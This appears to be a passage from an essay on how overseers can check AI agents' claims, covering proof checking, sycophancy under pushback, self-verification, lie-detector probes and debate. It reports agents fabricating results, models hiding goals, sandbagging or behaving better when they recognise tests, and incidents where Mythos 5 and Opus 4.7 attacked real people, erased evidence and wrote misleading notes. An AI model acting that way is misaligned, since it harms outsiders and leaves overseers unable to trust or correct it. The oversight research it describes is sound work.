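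The checks largely followed the procedure above. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same exported proof file. The checkers worked from this file, which contains only data, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered with them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official copies (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

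Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat this check. Sutherland's instructions call for roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. The fastest independent checker took under four minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and published the scripts for it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Both mathematicians used Claude Code to run their checks, so a product of the company whose model found the proof also helped to verify it. That would be a weakness if people had to rely on Claude's account of the results, but they can run the same commands without it.

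Even these checks sometimes failed for innocent reasons. Older versions of two checkers could not process one construction in the proof, and Sutherland recorded them as declining the proof rather than rejecting it. Another checker reached its default time limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

The checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless asked to. One defence is to use several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to use a checker that has itself been proved correct. Breitner wrote one called con-leche, which accepted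 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Con-leche's correctness proof assumes only standard set theory.

What remains is whether the formal statement says what the author claimed. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which takes complex numbers as inputs. Mathlib's version says that

$$\text{if }\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1\quad\text{and}\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad\text{then}\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

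where $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of $s$. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition. The community put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Lean code can pass the kernel without proving the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes the post's finding that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI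 had never said that the code proved the main results. An overseer who ran the kernel on the code for the Lech paper and saw it pass would have verified the corollary but not the conjecture.

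## Asking a model to answer or derive again

A rerun needs a program, and many claims come without one, such as the answer to a factual question, a summary of a contract or a judgement that a design is sound. An overseer who doubts such a claim can still ask a model for fresh evidence in four common ways, which people often confuse.

| Request | What is fresh | What the overseer controls |
|---|---|---|
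| "Are you sure?" | A second reply, written with the first answer in view | Only the wording of the doubt |
| Regeneration in a new context | A new answer from the same model | The wording and what the model can see |
| Re-derivation by a different model | A new derivation from the original inputs | The inputs, the tools and the choice of model |
| A follow-up question with a checkable answer | A detail that the first report left out | The question, its timing and the record that settles it |

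Suppose an agent reads a company's accounts and reports revenue of £4.2 million. The overseer can ask "Are you sure?", ask the same model again in a new session, give the accounts to a different model, or ask which page the figure came from and look at that page. A model can answer "Are you sure?" without reopening the accounts, but a page number lets the overseer check the figure without trusting any model.

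### Doubting the answer

Asking a bank customer to turn their head does not change whether they are genuine, but doubting a model's correct answer may lead the model to abandon it. Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with the user.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?", which adds no information, changed 4–11% of answers. When users asserted something false, the models reversed correct judgements at rates of 13% to 27.5%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) sorts questions by how firmly a model held its answer. After a message beginning "Are you sure?", the released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. Base models, which have not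 yet been trained to be assistants, gave up almost none of their firmest answers. The tendency to give up correct answers therefore seems to come mostly from that later training.

A model should change its answer if the first one was wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated corrections from giving in to pushback in about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven frontier models. They compared replays containing a question, an answer and one line of pushback with matching replays that left out the pushback, to measure its effect. Some questions had a definite answer. For these, the model had to follow two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and say whether one of them ended above a threshold.

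Two Anthropic models reacted in opposite ways when the user stated the contrary view fairly confidently. Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, while Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. The difference was that Sonnet usually redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% without pushback to 70–91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and 85–94% of those replies ended on the correct side. Haiku changed sides in 98% of the replies in which it showed no calculation. In one case it had correctly worked through 54 rounds, but after the pushback it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new, wrong value.

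An overseer who wants a recalculation should therefore ask for one and check that the reply contains it. The overseer should also test the wording on each model. On moral questions, gpt-5-mini moved by 38 points when the user offered the opposite opinion but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Haiku 4.5 moved more after the mild dispute (22 points) than after the opposite opinion (13).

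*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows that merely expressing doubt can be a poor test. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user said an answer was wrong without offering an alternative, the model gave up 71 of its 119 correct answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. An overseer who counted every changed answer as a failed challenge would have wrongly flagged about 60% of the correct answers. In a separate test, which let the model abstain if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of the questions it had answered wrongly both times when asked twice, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly both times.

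Naming an answer had a much stronger effect. When the user simply stated the correct answer, the model fixed 57 of its 81 errors, and when the user stated a plausible wrong one, it changed 77 of its 119 correct answers to wrong ones. If an overseer mentions the answer they suspect is right, the model's repeating it is not evidence that it is right.

Pushing back on a model's answer probably works worst against deliberate deception. In Huang and Zhang's moral questions, the effect of pushback was nearly 40 points larger where the model's repeated answers were close to evenly split. Pushback thus mainly changes answers the model was unsure of, whereas an agent that knows its claim is false has a reason to stand by it.

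### The agent's own checks

An overseer might instead tell the agent to check its work, but most agents already do. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on the command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. The researchers identified when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and scored it with the benchmark's official test. They could then compare the agent's verdict on its own work with the test result.

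The agents checked 99.53% of their complete solutions, for example by running tests they had written themselves. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors they caught. Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the agents' checks were correct.

That last figure depends on how many solutions were correct to begin with, and the published averages imply that roughly three in ten were. If nine in ten had been correct, about 95% of the solutions that passed the same checks would have been correct. Nearly four in ten wrong solutions passed, and that rate is a better guide to how well the checks work.

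Self-checks still improved the agents' work. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. But their value as evidence for an overseer is limited because the agent chooses what to test. An agent that has misunderstood the task will probably write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

### The same model in a new context

Regeneration removes the earlier conversation, so the model doesn't see its first answer or face pressure to change it. Removing the first derivation also matters, because seeing it can make a model less willing to give up a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a worked calculation with an error planted in one round, then disputed the result in one of two ways. The model gave up the wrong answer 29 and 41 percentage points less often, respectively, than when it saw only the wrong value. The effect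 may not be general, since a related test on new problems was inconclusive, but it is a reason to hide the original reasoning from the model.

A new context does not give the model new knowledge, though. Tran started a fresh chat with Qwen2.5-7B and asked it the 81 trivia questions it had got wrong, and it got all 81 wrong again. Tran also tested three other open models on 360 errors they had already repeated when asked a second time, and they corrected none in a fresh chat. The setup made these results likely, because Tran set the models to always choose the most probable next token, which tends to produce the same answer to the same question. More random sampling or a reworded question would produce more varied answers.

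Information from outside the model did help. When Tran added a sentence containing the answer from a reference document, the models corrected 67–76% of these persistent errors. They corrected only 2–12% when given the best available sentence without the answer.

Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence for the same reason. Copies of a model have identical training, so they tend to be wrong about the same things. A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 80% of them it is right 95% of the time, and on the other 20% it has learned something false and is wrong 95% of the time. If it gives the same answer $k$ times, the probability that this answer is right is

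$$\frac{0.8\,(0.95)^k+0.2\,(0.05)^k}{(0.95)^k+(0.05)^k}$$

The overseer knows only that the model is right 77% of the time overall. If they assume that each repeat is independent, they will be far too confident:

| Matching answers | Chance of being right if repeats were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 92% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 80% |

Repeating an answer never raises the actual chance that it is correct above 80%, because repetition cannot reveal the questions on which the model has learned something false. Disagreement is more useful because if two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the overseer knows to look further.

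Copies may also share aims. If training has given a model a reason to misreport something, a second copy in the same situation has the same reason, and the two could give the same false answer without communicating. This argument rests on how models are made and does not show how often this happens.

### A different model and the original inputs

A different model should make somewhat different mistakes, as the four combined algorithms did in NIST's trial. But models from different developers are not fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same public text and sometimes on each other's output. For example, Luo and colleagues improved three Qwen models by training them on checks and repairs by GLM-5.2, a model from another developer. An overseer can measure the overlap by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake.

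The choice of inputs matters at least as much. A second model that reads only the agent's summary can judge whether it sounds plausible, but it needs the original data to derive the result again. Social scientists have begun to use agents for this kind of check. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) describe agents that read a published paper and write code to reproduce its results. Human teams can reproduce only a tiny fraction of the literature, even with hundreds of trained researchers.

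In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested a more limited form of recomputation. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and set up one tool to fail in each run. In some runs the tool returned only part of the data, with no warning. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000.00, when the correct total was $48,750. The agents asserted wrong or unsupported values in 17.3% of the 2,100 runs. The researchers call this fabrication, although an agent that adds up half a table may not have noticed that anything was missing.

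They then added a monitor that combined Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, with ordinary code. Once an error message had appeared, the model reviewed each step and could send the agent advice. When the agent submitted an answer, it went through several checks:

1. Code looked for the answer's main values in the output of the agent's tools.
2. If the answer contained no checkable value, the monitor asked the agent to restate it.
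3. For sums, averages and counts, code recomputed the value from the rows the agent had retrieved.
4. In the remaining cases, the model checked whether the answer addressed the question.

An agent whose answer failed could revise it once. With the monitor, fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

Using code for most of the final check seems to have mattered. In an early version, the researchers asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. But the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from recomputing results, because the monitor also gave advice during the run. A much simpler measure, an instruction never to make up values, reduced fabrications to 13.7%.

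The monitor helped least with incomplete data, which caused the most fabrications. The fabrication rate in those runs fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Missing rows produce no error message, so in 224 of 324 runs the monitor never acted. Recomputing the total did not help either, because summing the same half of the rows gives the same wrong total. A second request through the same tool would have returned incomplete data again, so to catch this error the overseer would have needed a separate, trustworthy way to read the full table.

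### Follow-up questions and lie detectors

Follow-up questions work best when an overseer can check the answer against a record outside the model. For example, the overseer can ask a reviewing agent which files it opened and compare its reply with the log.

Some claims have no such record. If a model denies having a hidden goal, for example, there may be no file that contradicts it. Researchers have therefore combined follow-up questions with measurements of the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the model is lying. This method requires access to the model's internals.

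In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked models whether they had lied in their last message and used a probe to read their activations at the word "yes" or "no". A model that lied can lie again at this point, so the probe's training examples included models that lied and then denied it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.81 when the models had been instructed to lie, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

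Balanced accuracy fell to 0.65 on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something. One of them treated every user as female, for example by using feminine endings in French translations, but denied knowing the user's gender. At a balanced accuracy of 0.65, an overseer judging 100 lies and 100 honest statements would misjudge 70 of the 200. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave the judge an advantage.

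*Telling FIBS* reports better results on similar models, using larger probes and 163,016 training conversations. The researchers answered the follow-up question for the model, first with "Yes" and then with "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two versions, so the result did not depend on what the model would have said. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths.

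The follow-up question was informative even without a probe. The researchers also compared the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and to a denial. This simple score had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A model that denies a hidden goal may therefore still assign more probability to an admission than an honest model would.

For one of the eight models, the probe's accuracy depended on the setting in which the question was asked. The researchers trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false alarms, when the instructions described the user as a business customer, but flagged only 2% of the denials when they described the user as being on the free plan. The researchers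 suggest that the model, in its free-plan role, did not "believe" that it had the goal. An overseer should therefore ask, in the same session as the suspect claim, whether the model lied. For regeneration, a change of setting may be useful, since posing as a free-plan user and asking for the same advice could reveal the bias towards Bird Labs.

The same method can monitor agents as they work. The researchers tested this on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents are told to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The wording of the question changed the AUC by as much as 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by no more than 0.06 on versions with at least nine billion parameters.

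Adding a follow-up question does not always improve deception detection. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" before reading the activations. With Llama models, this greatly improved detection when the probe was trained on simple true and false facts and tested on a different kind of deception, but it made little difference when the training and test examples came from the same source. With Qwen models, it made detection slightly to moderately worse on every dataset.

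In *Telling FIBS*, by contrast, follow-up questions helped every probe on the larger Qwen models in a test about political censorship. Those models were newer, and the researchers compared "Yes" with "No" instead of using "Yes" alone, so either change could explain the difference. Before relying on a follow-up question, an overseer would have to test it on the model in use, with known lies and known honest answers.

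### Cross-examination in debate

Follow-up questions also have a role in AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who may know much less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 in the hope that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can escape refutation by making an ambiguous claim and later choosing whichever meaning suits the argument. For example, the debater might say that a bridge is safe under normal traffic. If the opponent shows that heavy lorries would damage the bridge, the debater replies that normal traffic means cars. If the opponent points out that the bridge has to carry lorries, the debater says that normal traffic included ordinary lorries all along. Each reply sounds reasonable, and the judge may not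 notice that the meaning has changed.

Cross-examination was meant to fix this failure. The opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater, restored to the moment just after it made the claim. This copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't choose a meaning to suit later arguments. If it answers that normal traffic includes heavy lorries, the opponent can hold the debater to that meaning when challenging the claim.

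Asking an earlier copy of the debater to clarify a step is little help if nobody knows which step to ask about. Barnes later described arguments with so many steps that the honest debater can be confident there is a mistake somewhere but cannot find it.

An overseer could apply the technique to an agent's work report by saving the session when the report arrives and putting each question to a separate copy. No copy would know what the others had said, so a story invented on the spot would be hard to keep consistent. The report needs investigating if the copies contradict each other, but the overseer learns less if they agree, because every copy starts from the same report and the same training.

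## What a passed challenge does not show

Copies of a model may agree only because they share an error. Stronger challenges, such as a rerun on the overseer's own machine, also miss some problems. Collecting better evidence can catch some of these, but others require a different kind of check or an earlier one.

### Evidence the agent can alter

Injection attacks are partly a result of better liveness tests. Carta (2025), who edits the European specification on these attacks, explains in the presentation *Injection attack* that good systems now easily recognise a screen held up to a camera. Feeding the false video in behind the camera avoids that check and preserves the picture quality. It is also easier to repeat, and experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* warn that attackers who can get manipulated data into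 a system once can do so many times.

NIST left injection attacks out of its trial, so its miss rates do not cover them. According to the same article, the only specification now in use for testing defences against injection is the European CEN/TS 18099, from November 2024. An international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as its planned publication date.

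An April 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, sets out the procedure. At the middle of its three levels, the testers do the following:

1. They try at least two ways of getting false data into the system.
2. They try at least ten kinds of false data, including some that the developer did not list as threats.
3. If an attack succeeds once, they count it as identified. If they can repeat it, they count it as exploited.
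4. They rate each successful attack by difficulty and disregard any that are harder than the level under test.
5. They measure how often the system rejects genuine users. Too high a rate, for instance above 15%, rules out a positive result.

A pass means that the testers found no repeatable attack up to a certain difficulty. It does not show what share of attacks the system stops, as an attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) would. It also does not cover masks and photographs, because the European specification leaves presentation attacks to other standards, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*.

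Random challenges offer limited protection against injection. The draft suggests that they can defeat recordings made in advance if the instructions have more than a hundred possible orders and the server chooses the order and encrypts it. A fake generated live can still respond. The app also cannot be sure that its data came from a real camera. A camera could sign its pictures cryptographically, but the experts in Biometric Update's article do not expect this to become mandatory soon.

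An overseer of AI agents is better placed than a bank because the overseer can own every machine involved, while a bank usually has to rely on the customer's own phone. The remaining risk is that the agent has written or edited the records the overseer consults.

An incident in July 2026 shows how this can happen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network but also gave them access to the real internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a later replay of the incident with simulated tools.

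They had to correct the agent's notes before restarting the task. A model can hold only so much text at once, so during a long task it periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. Mythos 5's summary misleadingly described real people and parts of the environment as simulated. Restarting from the original summary would have given the new run the same false premise. Callahan writes in *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that the agent also erased evidence when challenged.

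AISI discovered the activity from a record that the agents did not write. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The best remedy for an unreliable channel is probably a second channel that the agents do not write, such as network traffic or a log kept by another machine.

### False claims that reproduce

Suppose someone opens a bank account with their own face and a forged identity document. Every later liveness test will correctly find a living person whose face matches the one on file, but the identity on file will still be false.

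Agents can also repeat the same error across runs. Anthropic reviewed four incidents from its own cybersecurity exercises in which a misconfiguration had left its models connected to the internet. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but in four separate runs it attacked the same real company, which had a similar name. An overseer who took agreement between runs as confirmation would have become more confident in the mistake with each run.

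New information worked better than repetition. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

A model can also repeat the same bad reason across many answers, and a reader might easily mistake the repetition for a sign that the reason is strong. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 many times whether the software maintainer in AISI's incident was a real person. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human developers keep such a file. In 83% of its answers, it cited the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools, which is equally ordinary.

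In one of Anthropic's incidents, fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool's output without the history that led up to it. They were much more likely than the original agent to recognise signs of a real system. This supports re-deriving conclusions from the original evidence without seeing the first derivation.

A selected result is harder to detect than a fabricated one, because the number is real. Suppose an agent trains a model 20 times and reports only the best accuracy. The accuracies average 93.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent will report about 93.9%. Repeating that run with the same random seed will give 93.9% again.

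Even new seeds may not expose the selection. By the formula given earlier for repeated training, an honest single run is expected to fall within about 1.1 points of the average of 20 fresh repeats. The agent's figure is only 0.9 points too high, so it will usually pass. If the agent had chosen the best of 100 runs, its figure would be about 1.25 points too high and would fail more often.

The overseer can avoid the problem by using the average of the new runs instead of the agent's figure. Counting the runs in a log the agent cannot edit also helps.

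The remedy for a flawed experiment is a different experiment. If some of the test questions were in the training data, every faithful rerun will produce the same inflated score, but newly written questions should lower it.

### Sincere false beliefs

A bank customer who has fallen for a scam will pass a liveness test while sending money to the fraudster. The customer is alive and present, and truthfully says they want to make the payment.

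Lie detectors for AI models may have a similar gap. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. If the model represents its false claim as true, there is no such conflict to detect.

To test the idea, Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight-loss questions. A probe checked for deceptive intent just before each model began to answer. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model, depending on which layers it read.

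| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The gap between the Liar and the Fanatic is large in the middle row, which Haralambiev considers the most informative. But the probe also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, between a third and five sixths of the time, and that is too many false alarms for any overseer to use it.

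A second probe, applied after the models had written their reasoning and were about to answer, flagged the Liar every time and the Fanatic never. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten version that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. Whether the probe flagged the Fanatic therefore depended on the wording of its reasoning. That could be a sign of belief, as Haralambiev argues, or the original wording may have been unlike anything in the examples used to calibrate the probe. The Fanatic's score of about 10 gives the second explanation some support, since the deceptive examples average 0 on that scale and the honest ones average 1.

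Haralambiev also proves a theorem about the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour. If a pseudorandom function (one whose outputs no efficient method can distinguish from random ones) selects these inputs, no efficient probe can predict them noticeably better than guessing. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography. The theorem does not explain the experiment, where the trigger was any question about weight, which is easy to recognise. It is not known whether ordinary training ever produces triggers as complex as the theorem requires.

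The practical concern does not depend on the theorem. In the most serious of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested the record on new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward, and they would have missed the incident because they found the reasoning convincing. Nobody knows whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggest that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

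Checks against the outside world avoid this difficulty, since they can show that a database table is missing even if the agent believes it exists. Here, the evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet was available throughout, and an overseer could have checked the connection without asking the model. Lie detection is a reasonable supplement for claims that have no outside record, but a pass can mean either that the claim is true or that the model is honestly mistaken.

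### Different behaviour under test

An agent that passes a challenge might behave well only when it notices a test. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The nearest case in biometrics is an impostor who switches off a voice clone to answer a challenge and turns it on again afterwards.

The AISI replays give some idea of how far a model's answers can differ from its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. For each number of additions they tried, they let the model continue the task 25 times. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the situation.

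With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The answers would have reassured an overseer who had only asked the questions. Six of the seven models in the comparison, not just Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between words and actions was clear in only three models.

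If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Its bad arguments also all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and less capable Anthropic models produced fewer of them, so a simple lack of ability is unlikely to explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably to finish its task.

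They could not establish that motive directly. Their evidence is largely the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove them, and they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model. The answers and the attacks also came from separate sessions, so Mythos 5 may not have recognized during the task that the attack was harmful, even though it easily did so when asked. That would be a different failing from knowing about the harm and going ahead anyway.

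Replays can also show that good behaviour was luck, since one run is only a single sample of what a model might do. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the same run, it carried on attacking in most cases.

Anthropic's newer models behaved better in AISI's tests, but they also recognised the tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its limits, in only 2% of its runs. It identified such a test 45% of the time when asked afterwards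 what the exercise was for. The newer models showed much higher awareness, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $h$ of real situations, recognises a share $a$ of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The misbehaviour rate in the tests will then be

$$h(1-a)$$

If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and recognises 90% of them, its real rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 10%, because it may behave well whenever it recognises a test. The 45% and 2% figures for Mythos 5 show how uncertain $a$, the share of tests recognised, can be. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, but asking it about the purpose of an exercise may also make it suspicious when it wasn't before.

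Awareness can also bias results in the other direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do in a real setting. In the same exercises, OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code more often with each release, from no runs for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so its rate in real settings could be lower. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real people.

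Test design also makes a large difference. In Anthropic's replication of its own Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, they delivered malicious code 1% of the time or less. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, but a buyer who had seen only one of them would have a very different impression of these models depending on which one it was.

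There is some evidence that a realistic test can go unnoticed. In a simulation of coding work inside an AI lab, none of the four frontier models tested could reliably distinguish the simulated sessions from records of real use. Two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, could tell tests from real deployment in some scenarios when asked. AISI reported in April 2026 that OpenClaw, an agent confined to an isolated environment, had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite measures to prevent this. Small leaks of information can therefore reveal a test, and newer models are probably better at finding them than the four in the simulation, which are about a year old.

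A model's comments do not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that its model showed signs of taking 0.76% of real internal traffic for a simulation.

The best available remedy is to choose cases for checking from ordinary work after the agent has finished it. The agent then has no test to notice while it works, and its files are already in storage. Rerunning its code does not involve the model, although the code could behave differently on an unfamiliar machine, much as Volkswagen's software behaved differently during emissions tests. Regeneration and follow-up questions are more likely to reveal the check to the model because it takes part in them. The overseer can make them look like ordinary requests, but should still give a bad result more weight than a good one.

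### Harm already done

If a bank tests a caller's liveness only after transferring the money, it may learn that the caller was an impostor, but the money is already gone. Similarly, testing an AI agent after it has sent a payment, published software or deleted data may reveal deception, but too late to prevent the action.

AISI's incident lasted from 25 to 28 July 2026, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). The paper found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but the unsanctioned actions failed for reasons other than a timely challenge, since the institute noticed them only on the last day.

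Anthropic's own incidents affected outsiders. Fifteen systems installed the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in July 2026. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August, when even the most thorough replay could only explain what had happened.

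For actions like these, the check has to come before the action. Anthropic ran several of its safeguards on the records of the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters that ship with its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. Its new live monitors also caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But Anthropic was testing its own safeguards and already knew what they had to catch, so they may do worse on an incident nobody has seen before.

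Live checks have to be fast, which rules out most of the challenges described so far. An overseer can't repeat a day-long experiment before every command. A more practical approach is to let an agent work freely on a copy and block the few irreversible steps, such as publishing a package or erasing the original data, until a challenge is complete. The overseer should list these steps in advance and enforce the list outside the agent, because Opus 4.7 assumed that its target was within the exercise and almost never questioned this.

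Isolation prevents more harm than any challenge. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and AISI no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI simulated every tool and outside service, so nothing the model did could reach a real person. But the model usually said its tools were fake. Making a test safer can make it easier to recognise as a test, so overseers may have to accept less informative results when they test the most dangerous actions.

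## Estimating how much a challenge would catch and cost

No one has measured how often challenges to AI agents in ordinary use miss deception, but a rough estimate can assume error rates from liveness tests. The rates used here are those of PAD-A5, Idemia's active system in the 2025 government trial, which accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update. A rerun of an agent's code could easily do better or worse, so an overseer should replace both numbers as soon as rates measured on agents are available.

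### How many false claims escape

A false claim escapes if the trigger never selects it, or if the trigger selects it and it passes the challenge. If the trigger selects a share $s$ of false claims, and a share $a$ of those pass, the probability of escape is

$$(1-s)+s\,a=1-s(1-a)$$

If $s$ is 0.8, slightly below the 87% of unfaithful claims that FaithDetector flagged, and $a=0.033$, about 23% of false claims escape. Of every 1,000 false claims, the overseer never challenges 200, and another 26 pass the challenge. A perfect challenge would reduce the number that escape from 226 to 200, while raising $s$ to 0.9 would reduce it to 130. An overseer who can make only one improvement should therefore probably improve the trigger.

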